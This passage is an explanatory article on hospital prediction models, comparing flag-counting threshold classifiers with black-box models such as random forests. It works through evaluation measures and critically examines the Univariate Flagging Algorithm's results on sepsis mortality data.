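# Threshold-based classifiers and black-box models in predicting hospital outcomes

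## Threshold classifiers, black-box models and the measures used to compare them

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that uses facts about a patient, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results, to estimate how likely an outcome is. In hospitals the outcome is often death, transfer to intensive care or readmission, and staff can use the estimate to decide whom to watch more closely or whom to send home. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) report in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* that researchers have built more than 600 models for covid-19 alone, and that very few models for any disease reach routine use.

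A threshold, or cut-point, is a value of one variable that splits patients into two groups, such as a blood sodium of 135 milliequivalents per litre (mEq/L). A flag is a yes-or-no marker that a patient's value lies beyond a threshold. A threshold-based classifier predicts by counting flags, adding points for them or applying if-then rules to them. A black-box model is one whose workings users cannot follow, because they are too complex or because the model's owner keeps them secret. A hospital choosing between the two kinds has to weigh how much accuracy it gives up with a threshold-based classifier against what its clinicians and auditors gain from being able to read the model.

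### Three predictions for one patient

In this invented example, a nurse has just recorded four measurements for a woman on a general ward. The hospital wants to predict whether she will deteriorate, meaning that she will die or need intensive care within two days. The thresholds and points below are also invented.

| Measurement | Her value | Flag if | Flag? | Points by range | Her points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
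| Temperature | 35.7°C | below 36 | yes | 36 or more: 0; 35 to 35.9: 1; below 35: 2 | 1 |
| Breaths per minute | 23 | above 22 | yes | 20 or fewer: 0; 21 to 24: 2; 25 or more: 3 | 2 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 104 mmHg | below 100 | no | 110 or more: 0; 100 to 109: 1; below 100: 3 | 1 |
| Sodium | 133 mEq/L | below 135 | yes | 135 or more: 0; 130 to 134: 1; below 130: 2 | 1 |
| Total | | | 3 flags | | 5 points |

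The flag count is the simplest of the models. The patient has three flags out of four, so if the ward's rule is to call a doctor at two or more, the nurse calls. Anyone can do this in their head, but the count ignores how far each measurement is from its threshold. Her blood pressure of 104 counts the same as a healthy 125, and a temperature of 35.9°C counts the same as one of 33°C.

A point score recovers some of that detail. It assigns whole-number points to ranges of each variable and adds them up, so her blood pressure now adds a point. A printed key converts the total into a risk; for example, 5 points might mean 12%. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes such a score as a sparse linear model with integer coefficients, meaning a short weighted sum in which every weight is a whole number. Physicians have devised hundreds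 of these scores by hand, and an algorithm can also choose the variables and points from data. If-then rules are similar. A ward could write "if breaths are above 22 and sodium is below 135, call the doctor", and a small decision tree is a set of such rules arranged as branches.

A random forest is a large collection of decision trees built from the records of past patients. To grow each tree, the algorithm draws a random sample of the records with replacement, so some patients appear more than once and about a third do not appear at all. To split the sample into two groups, it picks a few variables at random, such as breathing rate and sodium, tries out cut-points on each, and keeps the cut-point that makes the groups as uniform in outcome as possible. *Binary Classification* (2024) gives Gini impurity as a usual measure. For a yes-or-no outcome, it equals 2p(1 − p), where p is the share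 of the group that deteriorated, and it is zero when everyone in the group had the same outcome.

Suppose the sample holds 1,000 patients, of whom 50 deteriorated. The impurity is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095. A cut at 22 breaths per minute separates 200 patients with faster breathing, 30 of whom deteriorated, from the other 800, 20 of whom deteriorated. The impurities of the two groups are 0.255 and 0.049, and their average, weighted by group size, is 0.090. If no other available cut gives a lower average, the tree splits there. The algorithm then repeats the search inside each group, with a new random choice of variables each time, until the groups reach some minimum size.

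The invented patient goes down this tree by way of "breaths above 22" and "sodium below 134" and lands in a final group where 8 of 40 past patients deteriorated. This tree therefore puts her risk at 20%. A second tree, from another random sample, happens to split on blood pressure first and puts her at 4%. The forest averages several hundred such answers and arrives at, say, 11%. (In 2001 Breiman, in *Random Forests*, had the trees vote for the most popular class; averaging their probabilities is a common variant.)

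A single tree has to grow large to make use of many variables, and a large tree fits the sample it was trained on too closely. Randomness makes the trees err in different directions, so averaging them cancels much of the error without making the trees much cruder, as *Classic machine learning methods* (2023) explains.

The random forest also uses thresholds, since every split in its trees is a cut-point. A doctor with enough patience could follow any one tree, but nobody can keep track of hundreds of trees, each with its own cut-points for sodium, and say how a sodium of 133 affected the 11% predicted for this woman.

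Logistic regression, another common model in hospital research, multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds the results to a constant to get a sum z, and converts z into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). It has no thresholds, so if the weight for breathing rate is 0.1, each extra breath per minute raises the odds of deterioration by about a tenth, whether the rate goes from 14 to 15 or from 30 to 31. A logistic regression with few variables and a published formula is neither a threshold-based classifier nor a black box.

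Gradient boosting also uses trees, but small ones in sequence. It starts by predicting the same risk for every patient, such as the average of 5%. Each tree then slightly adjusts the predictions for groups of patients to reduce the errors left by the previous trees, often over hundreds of rounds. The final prediction is the starting figure plus all the adjustments, which makes it about as hard to follow as a forest's. *XGBoost* (2016) introduced a fast version that became a standard choice among data scientists.

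### What "interpretable" can mean

People call a model interpretable for several reasons, and Lipton (2016) complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that they seldom say which. Lipton calls a model decomposable if every input, weight and step has a plain meaning, as "sodium below 135" does. A stricter test is simulatability, which requires that a person can work through the whole model by hand in reasonable time. The flag count and the point score pass both tests. A logistic regression on 2,000 variables passes only the first, because each weight is readable but the sum would take too long to do by hand.

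Lipton's distinction also raises doubts about some models usually considered interpretable. A very long list of rules or a very deep tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Weights that are easy to read can also mislead. In a model of flu risk, the weight on flu vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency, because these influence who gets the vaccine.

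A model can also be a black box because its owner keeps the formula secret. The End of Life Care Index, which Epic Systems supplies with its electronic medical record software, is a logistic regression that predicts death within a year. Epic shows customers a detailed brief on the model but does not publish the brief or the list of variables, according to *Comparison of 1-year mortality predictions from vendor-supplied versus academic model* (Gensheimer, Lu and Ramchandran, 2025). The index is therefore a black box to outside auditors, even though its arithmetic is simple. CLMBR-T-base, by contrast, is a large model trained on the records of about 2.5 million Stanford patients. It is too complex to work by hand, but *EHRSHOT* (2023) released its weights to researchers who sign a data use agreement, so they can run and test it. Rudin notes that the two kinds of black box have different, though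 related, consequences. Outsiders at least know which variables go into a complex but open model, whereas they may be unable even to submit a test patient to a secret one.

A post-hoc explanation, by contrast, is an account of a black-box prediction that a separate method produces after the model is built. For the invented patient, the output might be that her breathing rate added four percentage points to the forest's 11%. That sentence is readable, but it comes from an approximation of the forest. Rudin objects that the approximation cannot be fully faithful, because if it were, the hospital could discard the forest and use the explanation instead. An explanation that agrees with the model for 90% of patients is wrong for the other 10%, and the doctor does not know which patients those are. Rudin concludes that high-stakes decisions call for readable models. Lipton, however, allows that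 post-hoc explanations can be useful even when they do not reveal how the model works, and points out that people's explanations of their own decisions are of this kind too.

### Counting right and wrong alerts

A hospital that uses a model to predict risk has to set an alert level, the predicted risk at which staff receive a warning. Each patient then falls into one of four groups, depending on whether staff receive a warning and whether the patient deteriorates. The table shows these groups for an invented ward of 1,000 patients, 50 of whom deteriorate.

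| | Deteriorated | Did not deteriorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alert | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flagged, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom it did not flag, here 855 of 950, or 90%. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that the outcome followed, here only 40 of 135, or 30%, so about seven in ten alerts are false.

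The nurse's view is more practical because PPV starts from the alert. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) points out that sensitivity and specificity start from the outcome, which nobody knows yet when the alert sounds. But PPV depends heavily on how common the outcome is. If only 10 of the 1,000 patients deteriorated, the same sensitivity and specificity would yield 8 true alerts and 99 false ones, a PPV of about 7%. PPVs from wards with different death rates are therefore not comparable.

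Accuracy is the share of all patients whom the model classified correctly, here 895 of 1,000, or 89.5%. It is a poor measure when the outcome is rare. A model that never raised an alert would score 95% because it would be right about all 950 stable patients, but it would miss all 50 patients who needed help.

Choosing the alert level is a medical judgement about whether missed cases or false alerts are worse. Van Calster and colleagues explain that acting at a predicted risk of 10% means accepting up to nine false alerts for each true one. At that level, a measure called net benefit is the share of all patients with true alerts minus one ninth of the share with false alerts. If the ward had set its level at 10%, the model's net benefit would be 0.040 − 0.095/9, or about 0.029. This is better than alerting for nobody, which scores zero, or alerting for everybody, which would score 0.050 −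 0.950/9, or about −0.056.

### Ranking patients and estimating risks

Lowering the alert level catches more patients who will have the outcome but also flags more who will not, so one pair of sensitivity and specificity values describes a model at only one alert level. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarizes performance across all alert levels. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alert rate (one minus specificity) at each level. The area under it equals the chance that the model ranks a random patient who had the outcome above a random patient who did not, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The ward above has 50 × 950 = 47,500 such pairs, and an AUROC of 0.85 means that the model orders 85% of them correctly, counting each tie as half. Ties are common when the model is a flag count on four measurements, because the count can take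 only five values.

AUROC depends only on the order in which a model ranks patients by predicted risk. Van Calster and colleagues observe that dividing every predicted risk by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, although even the sickest patient would then appear safe. The invented patient's predicted risk would fall from 11% to 0.11%, and an alert set at 10% would never go off.

Calibration measures how closely predicted risks match observed rates. Of the patients to whom a model gives a 10% risk, about 10 in 100 should have the outcome. A crude check compares the average predicted risk with the observed rate, so a model that predicts 10% on average for a ward where 5% of patients deteriorate is overestimating. A finer check is the calibration slope, which is ideally 1 and falls below 1 when predictions are too extreme, meaning too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones.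 Researchers report calibration far less often than AUROC, according to Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) in *Calibration*. The omission does little harm when a hospital only wants to know whom to see first, but a doctor who plans to tell a family the predicted risk needs to know whether it is accurate.

### Overfitting and validation

Any model can perform well on the patients whose records were used to train it. Overfitting happens when a model fits chance patterns in those records along with the real ones. For example, a decision tree that grows without limit might create a branch for one man who died with a sodium of 131 and a temperature of 37.2°C, and that branch would not help predict outcomes for other patients. An overfitted model ranks new patients less accurately, and its predicted risks are too extreme. Flexible methods are more prone to overfitting when data are scarce,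 but simple ones can overfit too, because a researcher who tries fifty sodium thresholds and keeps the best is also fitting chance patterns. A model that is too simple, however, misses real patterns.

Cross-validation is a common safeguard against overestimating a model's performance. The researcher splits the records into, say, ten groups, builds the model on nine and tests it on the tenth, repeats this until each group has served once as the test, and averages the ten results. The researcher then builds the final model on all the records. To keep the test unbiased, the researcher has to redo every choice that drew on the data, including the choice of thresholds, in each round.

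Cross-validation tests a model on patients from the same source as those used to build it. External validation, in the strict sense, tests a finished model on patients from hospitals whose data were not used to build it. Some researchers also count testing on later patients from the same hospital, which is a weaker test. Other hospitals may treat sicker patients, measure things differently or admit people for different reasons. A model built at a hospital with high mortality will tend to overestimate risk at one with low mortality. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that no test can establish a model as valid everywhere, and that researchers should keep checking it across many places and over time.

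## Counting warning flags to predict death from sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors already assess it partly by thresholds. For example, international guidelines count a body temperature below 36°C as low. In one group of 512 sepsis patients, 57.1% of those below 36°C died, compared with 30.9% of the whole group. A temperature above 36°C predicted survival poorly.

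Sheth (2015) introduced a program that finds thresholds like this one automatically in an MIT master's thesis, *Predicting mortality for patients in critical care*. The program, called the Univariate Flagging Algorithm (UFA), examines one variable at a time. Sheth, Welsch and Markuzon (2016) described it in a preprint, *The Univariate Flagging Algorithm (UFA)*, and Sheth, Gerovitch and colleagues (2019) published a revised version in a journal under the same short title.

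The 512 patients came from MIMIC II, a public database of more than 30,000 adult intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital. The researchers selected patients whose main diagnosis on admission was sepsis and computed 218 variables from the first four days of each stay. Some were fixed, such as demographics, and others described how a laboratory value or vital sign changed over time. More than 65% of the patients had at least one value missing.

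### Finding a threshold for one variable

For each variable, UFA looks for up to two thresholds, one below the median and one above it. The search below the median has four steps.

1. The program divides the range from the lowest value to the median into 50 equal segments, whose ends serve as candidate cut-points. It leaves out the five lowest values, because a threshold that only a handful of patients cross is of little use.
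2. For each candidate, it works out the death rate among patients beyond the cut-point. It compares this with the death rate in the interquartile range, which is the middle half of patients when the program sorts them by that variable.
3. It expresses the comparison as a number, Z, and keeps the candidate whose Z is farthest from zero.
4. It accepts that candidate as a threshold only if Z is above 2.576 or below −2.576. For a single cut-point chosen in advance, chance alone would produce so large a Z only 1% of the time.

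The program then repeats the search between the median and the highest value. A positive Z marks a high-risk threshold and a negative Z a low-risk one. The formula is

Z = (p_out − p_mid) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n_out + 1/n_mid) )

n_out and p_out are the number of patients beyond the cut-point and their death rate, n_mid and p_mid are the same figures for patients in the interquartile range, and p is the death rate of the two groups pooled. The numerator is the difference between the two groups' death rates. The denominator is roughly the difference that chance would typically produce in groups of those sizes.

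For example, UFA set the threshold for mean arterial pressure, the average blood pressure over a heartbeat, at 67.4 mmHg, and 55.8% of the 86 patients below that value died. If all 512 patients had a reading, 256 of them are in the interquartile range. Sheth and colleagues do not give the death rate of those 256, so the calculation uses an assumed 27%. The pooled rate is (0.558 × 86 + 0.27 × 256)/342, or about 0.342, and Z is 0.288/√(0.342 × 0.658 × (1/86 + 1/256)), or about 4.9. The table compares this threshold with two invented cut-points for the same variable.

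| Cut-point | Patients beyond it | Death rate | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter (invented) | 20 | 65% | 3.6 |
| 67.4 mmHg (published) | 86 | 55.8% | 4.9 |
| Looser (invented) | 120 | 50% | 4.4 |

The stricter cut-point picks out patients who were more likely to die, but there are only 20 of them, so chance could more easily explain their high death rate. The looser one covers more patients but includes healthier ones. Z is largest in between, where it balances purity (the share of patients beyond the cut-point who died) against support (the number of patients beyond it). An older technique, the Patient Rule Induction Method, lets the user choose that balance.

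UFA also differs from a decision tree, which scores a cut-point by how well it separates patients on both sides. UFA's Z does not measure how mixed the outcomes are among patients on the normal side. This suits a variable like temperature, since a normal value is uninformative even though a low one is alarming.

One small flaw is that the test counts some patients in both groups when a candidate cut-point lies between the 25th percentile and the median. These patients are both beyond the cut-point and within the interquartile range, although the formula assumes two separate groups. The overlap pulls the two death rates together, so it probably makes UFA miss some thresholds near the median rather than produce false ones.

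Several of the thresholds that UFA found in the sepsis data are close to values that doctors already use. The temperature threshold was 35.97°C, and 57.9% of patients below it died. The sodium threshold was 134.9 mEq/L, just under the normal range of 135 to 145, and 55.9% of the 59 patients below it died. The phosphorus threshold was 4.5 mg/dL, a little above the normal limit of 4.1, and 52.7% of the 93 patients above it died. These matches are encouraging because nobody had given the program the clinical limits. But most of the 218 variables have no known limit to compare with, and Sheth and colleagues extrapolated from the few that do.

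### From flags to a prediction

In the sepsis data UFA found 95 high-risk thresholds and 43 low-risk ones, which makes 138 flags in all.

The simpler of two classifiers, N-UFA (for "number of flags"), counts each patient's high-risk and low-risk flags, giving every flag a weight of one. The two counts are plotted as a point on a chart, with one count on each axis. Linear discriminant analysis, a standard technique, then draws a straight line that separates predicted deaths from predicted survivors. For example, a hypothetical patient with 30 high-risk and 6 low-risk flags would probably be predicted to die, and one with 12 high-risk and 14 low-risk flags would probably be predicted to survive. Sheth and colleagues considered curved boundaries and more flexible methods, but judged them harder to explain to a doctor.

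N-UFA needs no complicated treatment of missing values. If a patient has no sodium reading, for example, the program leaves that patient out of the search for a sodium threshold but still uses their other values.

The other classifier, RF-UFA, feeds the 138 flags instead of the original measurements into a random forest. Its inputs are as readable as N-UFA's, but the forest combines them in hundreds of trees, so RF-UFA is a black-box model.

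### Results on 512 patients

Sheth and colleagues compared the two classifiers with four common methods, using ten-fold cross-validation. One of the four, the support vector machine, looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between deaths and survivors. The table gives the results, plus a baseline that predicts survival for everyone. The number after each ± is half the width of the published confidence interval.

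| Model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| N-UFA | 77.5% ± 2.4 | 0.819 ± 0.022 |
| RF-UFA | 78.1% ± 2.3 | 0.800 ± 0.021 |
| Random forest | 79.0% ± 2.1 | 0.823 ± 0.028 |
| Support vector machine | 79.4% ± 3.2 | 0.555 ± 0.225 |
| Single decision tree | 68.8% ± 2.9 | 0.626 ± 0.051 |
| Logistic regression | 68.7% ± 3.0 | 0.698 ± 0.056 |
| Predict survival for everyone | 69.1% | 0.5 |

Counting flags (N-UFA) performed almost as well here as the random forest. It classified about 397 of the 512 patients correctly, compared with about 404 for the random forest, and the AUROCs differ by 0.004.

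RF-UFA and the ordinary random forest are the same kind of model, but RF-UFA uses only flags as inputs. Its AUROC is 0.023 lower, perhaps because reducing a measurement to a yes-or-no flag discards information. RF-UFA's AUROC is also 0.019 lower than that of N-UFA, which only counts the flags, even though RF-UFA can use combinations of them. The 158 deaths in the data may have been too few for the forest to find useful combinations. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

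The published intervals are probably also too narrow. For an AUROC of 0.82 measured on 158 deaths and 354 survivors, the usual formula gives a margin of error of about 0.04, roughly twice the margin in the table. The results are therefore consistent with either the forest or the flag count being better by a few hundredths.

Sheth and colleagues also tried UFA on two well-known sets of medical records with few variables, and it did better than the other methods on one and worse on the other. In the Pima diabetes data, N-UFA's error rate was 18.2%, against 24.1% for the random forest and 23.0% for logistic regression. In the Wisconsin breast cancer data, N-UFA's error rate was 6.8%, against 4.1% for the random forest, and was more than double the support vector machine's 2.7%.

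Accuracy and AUROC also don't show how many deaths the sepsis model caught or how many false alarms it raised, which a doctor would most want to know. N-UFA's 397 correct answers could mean that it caught 95 of the 158 deaths and raised 52 false alarms, or that it caught 63 and raised 20. Sheth and colleagues report neither sensitivity nor positive predictive value for these patients, so there is no way to tell. They also did not check calibration, and N-UFA as they describe it gives a yes or no and a distance from the line, without a predicted risk.

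The 2019 article is also unclear about what the models were predicting and when. It calls the outcome in-hospital death in one place and death by day four in another, while the variables cover the first four days. If some patients died during those days, their variables may include measurements from their last hours, when blood pressure is often collapsing. Such deaths would be easy to identify with any model, and the doctor would have little time left to act on the warning.

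### Whether the rival models had a fair chance

Logistic regression and the single decision tree ranked patients better than chance, but they were right slightly less often than the table's baseline, a rule that predicts survival for everyone. N-UFA's higher accuracy than these two models therefore does not by itself show that it predicts well.

The regression probably failed because it overfitted badly. The data included about 158 deaths and 218 variables. A common rule of thumb for ordinary logistic regression is to have at least ten deaths per variable, which would allow only about 15 variables here. The usual remedy is a penalised regression, which shrinks the weights towards zero and can drop variables altogether. Sheth and colleagues probably did not use one. They ran the rival methods in the statistics program R with its built-in settings, and they cite add-on packages for the support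 vector machine, the tree and the forest, but none for penalised regression.

Both the preprint and the article leave a better regression out of the comparison. Sheth's 2015 thesis had already named three promising methods: UFA, a random forest and a regression on five well-chosen variables. All three clearly beat SOFA, a score that intensive-care doctors widely use. The five-variable regression is the natural competitor for a hospital that wants a readable model, because it is easier to read than 138 flags.

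Missing values further disadvantaged the other methods, which needed complete data. The researchers filled each gap with the variable's average, which makes a patient with no recorded phosphorus look like one with ordinary phosphorus. It also hides the fact that nobody ordered the test, which can be informative because doctors order more tests for patients who worry them. Better ways of filling gaps existed, and the comparison didn't include gradient boosting, although programs such as XGBoost can handle missing values without filling them.

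The support vector machine's accuracy and AUROC are hard to reconcile. Its accuracy was the highest, ten points above the baseline, so it must have separated deaths from survivors fairly well, yet its AUROC of 0.555 is close to guessing. The software may have reversed the direction of the scores in some rounds of cross-validation, so that a high score meant death in one round and survival in another. A model with an AUROC of 0.80 would then appear to have 0.20 in the reversed rounds. Six rounds at 0.80 and four at 0.20 would average 0.56, with an interval about as wide as the published one. If so, the support vector machine ranked patients about as well as N-UFA.

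The random forest is therefore the only black-box model in the table that clearly got a reasonable test. Forests tend to work well on default settings, although filling in missing values with averages probably hurt this one somewhat. It barely beat a simpler method, which is not unusual for sepsis. Mayaud (2014), in *Prediction of mortality in septic patients with hypotension*, studied 2,143 patients from the same database who had sepsis and low blood pressure. Random forests and support vector machines that used the same variables as APACHE-IV, a standard intensive-care score, did no better than its AUROC of 0.733.

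### Deleting and disturbing the data

Hospital records contain many gaps and errors, so Sheth and colleagues also deliberately corrupted the sepsis data. In one test they deleted half of the values at random. In another they added random noise to half of the values, with the same spread as the variable itself. Each cell in the table gives accuracy followed by AUROC.

| Model | Original data | Half deleted | Half disturbed |
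|---|---|---|---|
| N-UFA | 77.5%, 0.819 | 76.2%, 0.790 | 75.8%, 0.796 |
| Random forest | 79.0%, 0.823 | 71.9%, 0.771 | 76.3%, 0.802 |
| Logistic regression | 68.7%, 0.698 | 58.3%, 0.598 | 68.8%, 0.681 |

Flag counting did best when values were deleted. The forest lost 7.1 points of accuracy and ended barely above the 69.1% baseline, while N-UFA lost 1.3 points. A count should tolerate random deletion because patients tend to keep their order. If half of the values disappear, a patient with 40 high-risk flags keeps about 20 and a patient with 12 keeps about 6. N-UFA's advantage in AUROC was smaller, at 0.019. When the values were disturbed instead, the forest stayed slightly ahead on both accuracy and AUROC.

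The deletion test has two weaknesses as a guide to hospital use. Missing values were again filled in with averages for the forest, this time for half of the data, so the results reflect that crude method as much as the forest itself. Gaps in hospital records are also not random, because patients who seem well may have fewer blood tests and therefore more missing values.

On the Pima data, N-UFA handled missing values poorly even though far fewer were deleted. Deleting 10% of the values raised its error rate from 18.2% to 24.6%, while the forest's rose from 24.1% to 25.1%. This removed almost all of N-UFA's lead, and it is odd that deleting so few values had such a large effect.

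The strangest result comes from a leukaemia dataset, where the task is to tell two types of the disease apart from the activity of about 7,100 genes. N-UFA misclassified an average of 0.9% of test cases over 1,000 runs with complete data, but 0.0% with half of the values deleted. The random forest's error rate rose, as expected, from 5.9% to 27.2%. Sheth and colleagues do not comment on N-UFA's improvement.

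The drop in error may have a harmless explanation. UFA found about 1,200 thresholds in these data, and many genes carry the same information, so a count could stay accurate without half of them. That explains why the error did not rise, but not why it fell. The fall is small, though, and the standard version of the dataset has only 72 patients. If one patient caused most of the errors, and the researchers deleted values once and reused the result in all 1,000 runs, that deletion might by chance have removed the patient's misleading values every time.

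Another possibility is leakage, meaning that information about the test patients was used to build the model. Suppose the program chose its thresholds using all the patients and only then held some back for testing. Even for a gene unrelated to leukaemia type, the threshold would be slightly biased towards the right answer for the test patients, because their own values were used to set it. The bias from one gene would hardly matter, but N-UFA adds up more than a thousand flags. Deleting half of the values would leave about 36 patients per gene, so each patient would affect the threshold more and the leakage would grow. This would produce the pattern in the results, but nothing in the article shows that it happened, and Sheth and colleagues say that they validated the thresholds on previously unseen data.

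The same doubt affects the sepsis figures, because neither the preprint nor the article states whether UFA repeated its search within each of the ten rounds of cross-validation. If it did not, only the scores of N-UFA and RF-UFA are too high. The effect would be smaller than in the leukaemia data, because the sepsis data have far more patients and far fewer variables. MIMIC II is public, so another group could rerun the comparison to find out.

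### Thresholds that arise by chance

UFA's critical value of 2.576 limits false positives to 1% for one cut-point chosen in advance. But the program tries about 50 cut-points on each side of the median for each of 218 variables, nearly 22,000 tests in all, and keeps the most extreme result from each search. Some variables with no connection to death will therefore pass by luck.

Statisticians had warned about this kind of search long before. In *Suboptimal analysis using 'optimal' cutpoints*, Altman (1998) complained that cancer journals kept printing papers in which researchers tried every value of a tumour marker as a cut-point, or a set of equally spaced values, and called the one with the smallest P-value "optimal". (A P-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme.) Altman preferred to call this the minimum P-value method, and considered it misleading.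 UFA's search with equally spaced candidates is similar, although it compares each group with the interquartile range.

The tests in such a search are not independent, since nearly the same patients lie below a sodium of 134 as below 135. This overlap reduces the inflation of the false positive rate but does not remove it. *An adaptive microbiome α-diversity-based association analysis method* reports a simulation of six related measures of microbial diversity. When none of them had a real effect, picking the smallest of the six P-values gave a false positive about 17% of the time, compared with the intended 5% and the roughly 26% expected from six unrelated tests.

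For cut-points there is a formula that corrects the smallest P-value. *PrognoScan*, which describes a database of genes and cancer survival, applies it to every search:

corrected P = φ(z)(z − 1/z) ln((1 − ε)²/ε²) + 4φ(z)/z

In this formula, z is the test value for the smallest P-value, φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z, and ε is the share of patients at each end of the range where the program does not try cut-points. PrognoScan sets ε at 0.1. An apparent P-value of 0.01 (z = 2.576) then becomes about 0.16.

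UFA's search differs in its details, so the formula only roughly applies to it. But if 16% is about right for each variable, 218 variables unrelated to death would yield about 35 thresholds. At the nominal 1%, two searches per variable would yield only about 4. UFA found 138, so most of its thresholds probably reflect a real difference in death rates, but a few dozen may not. The researchers' output does not show which ones.

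A result can stop being statistically significant once it is corrected for the search for the best cut-point. *TMEM164 mRNA in Adult Glioblastoma* looked for a link between one gene's activity and survival in three groups of brain tumour patients. In one group, the best cut-point had a P-value of 0.0041, which rose to 0.094 after correction. In another, it rose from 0.0295 to 0.498. In the third, high activity was linked to better survival at the best cut-point, the opposite of the other two groups, and the corrected P-value was 0.700.

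Searching for the best cut-point also exaggerates the size of an effect, because it favours cut-points where luck has widened the difference. *A simulation study of cross validation* found that the best-looking cut-point overstated the relative risk by about 10% in simulated survival data. The death rates that Sheth and colleagues report beyond UFA's thresholds, such as 55.8% for low blood pressure, are therefore likely to be somewhat too high. They found a larger drop when they used UFA to predict landslides in Seattle. On days with 12 or more flags, a landslide was 14.8 times as likely as usual in the data used to build the model, but almost 8 times as likely in the data they had held back.

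Researchers in other fields have tried to correct for the problem. *Predicting the occurrence of major adverse cardiac events within 30 days*, a study of heart complications after vascular surgery, tried three correction formulas on the thresholds it found for a blood marker. *False Discovery Rates in PET and CT Studies with Texture Features*, a review of medical imaging research, corrected published P-values for the choice of cut-off and then for the number of variables tested. It did not adjust the P-values of studies that had validated their findings.

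Sheth and colleagues acknowledge the problem and rely on validation. Validation is a reasonable defence of N-UFA's accuracy, provided that the test patients played no part in choosing the thresholds. Chance flags add noise to the count, but the cross-validated score already reflects the resulting loss of accuracy. Validation is a weaker defence of the model's readability. An auditor who reads that some trend in a laboratory value "above 3.1" raises the risk of death will take it as a fact about sepsis, but the claim may be false even if the model's overall accuracy is good.

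A stricter test would remove most of the false flags but could also remove real ones. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. For 22,000 tests, it would require a Z of about 5.0. Assuming a 27% death rate in the interquartile range, low blood pressure, a well-established danger sign in sepsis, would narrowly fail with a Z of 4.9. Bonferroni's correction is too severe here because neighbouring cut-points are so similar. Sheth and colleagues mention it and a milder method that controls the share of false discoveries, but they did not try either.

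In the preprint, Sheth and colleagues checked how stable the thresholds are by bootstrapping, which draws new samples from the original patients with replacement and repeats the analysis on each. For temperature, 1,000 samples most often gave a threshold close to the original 35.97°C. They then took 100 samples for each variable and replaced every threshold with its most frequent value. This gave 5% fewer thresholds and moved 15.6% of the remaining ones by more than 5%, but N-UFA's AUROC did not change.

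That result supports the accuracy of the count but again raises doubts about the individual thresholds. If a sixth of them can move noticeably without affecting the AUROC, their exact values mean less than they appear to. A 5% shift is also large for some variables. For temperature it is 1.8°C and for sodium almost 7 mEq/L, enough to separate a normal value from a worrying one. For some variables the samples clustered around two values, which may mean that those variables have more than one useful threshold on the same side.

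### Reading 138 flags

Each flag can be stated in a plain sentence, such as "a mean arterial pressure below 67.4 goes with a higher death rate", so N-UFA is decomposable in Lipton's terms. It is less clearly simulatable, because a nurse would have to gather the patient's values, including trends over several days, and compare them with 138 thresholds. Someone could do this by hand, but nobody would do it at the bedside. A computer would count the flags, and the doctor would see a point on a chart.

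The chart alone shows that a patient has 30 high-risk flags and lies well beyond the line, but not whether the trouble is in the kidneys, the lungs or the circulation. The doctor would also need the list of flags. That list would be an exact and complete record of what led to the prediction, which no post-hoc explanation of a random forest can guarantee.

An auditor can make better use of this readability than a doctor can. An auditor with medical knowledge could go through all 138 thresholds in an afternoon and pick out any that make no sense, such as one that classes a dangerous value as low-risk. Deleting a suspect flag takes one line of code, and the effect on any patient's count is obvious. To find the same mistake in a random forest, the auditor would have to search hundreds of trees.

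Adding up the flags can count the same problem several times, because many of the 218 variables describe the same thing. A record of blood pressure over four days can supply an average, a lowest value, a value for the last day and a trend. If UFA finds a threshold for each, a patient whose pressure is low throughout may get four high-risk flags, while a patient with an equally dangerous abnormality that only one variable measures gets one. N-UFA weights every flag equally, so in effect it gives blood pressure four times the weight of the other abnormality. The effective weight of each measurement depends on how many variables the researchers happened to create from it.

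The straight line on the chart only partly corrects for this. Linear discriminant analysis sets the line using the flag counts of patients who died and those who survived, so it allows for totals that are inflated overall. It cannot correct the balance between blood pressure and sodium, because both have already been added into the same total. The effect on accuracy may be small, since N-UFA performed nearly as well as the forest. But a doctor could easily mistake thirty flags for thirty separate reasons for concern, when there may be only eight or ten.

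A later study of mosquitoes shows both the problem and a partial remedy. In *Statistical modeling of the effect of rainfall flushing on dengue transmission*, Benedum, Seidahmed and colleagues (2018) wanted to predict the days when heavy rain washed mosquito larvae out of storm drains in Singapore. They computed 38 rainfall variables, 20 of which were total rainfall over the previous one week, two weeks and so on up to twenty. Each total includes the shorter ones, so a single very wet week can raise all twenty. UFA found thresholds for 36 of the 38 variables.

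The researchers then counted the flags for daily and cumulative rainfall separately and used logistic regression to weight the two counts. A daily flag received a weight of 0.56, while a cumulative flag received only 0.20 because the cumulative flags overlapped heavily. A hospital could count sepsis flags in the same way, with separate counts for circulation, kidneys, breathing and so on. The doctor would then see which organs were in trouble, and a group with many versions of one measurement could receive a lower weight per flag. Sheth and colleagues suggest unequal weights as future work.

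The Singapore model was right on 92% of 107 days, compared with 77% for always predicting that no flushing would occur, and its AUROC was 0.94. The test was fairly easy because the researchers left out one day at a time and predicted it from all the others, and days close together share most of their rainfall history.

Natasha Markuzon, who helped develop UFA, also co-wrote the study, so it is not an independent test of the algorithm either. Every published test of UFA appears to have involved a member of the original team. Sheth and colleagues did not test N-UFA on patients from a second hospital or ask doctors to use it. They argue from its design that doctors would find it easier to understand and accept than a random forest.

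## Point scores learned from data for intensive-care mortality

Intensive-care units have used point scores to estimate the risk of death since the early 1980s. APACHE appeared in 1981, SAPS II in 1993, SOFA in 1996, APACHE IV in 2006 and OASIS in 2013. Most of these scores give more points the further a measurement, such as blood pressure, lies from normal.

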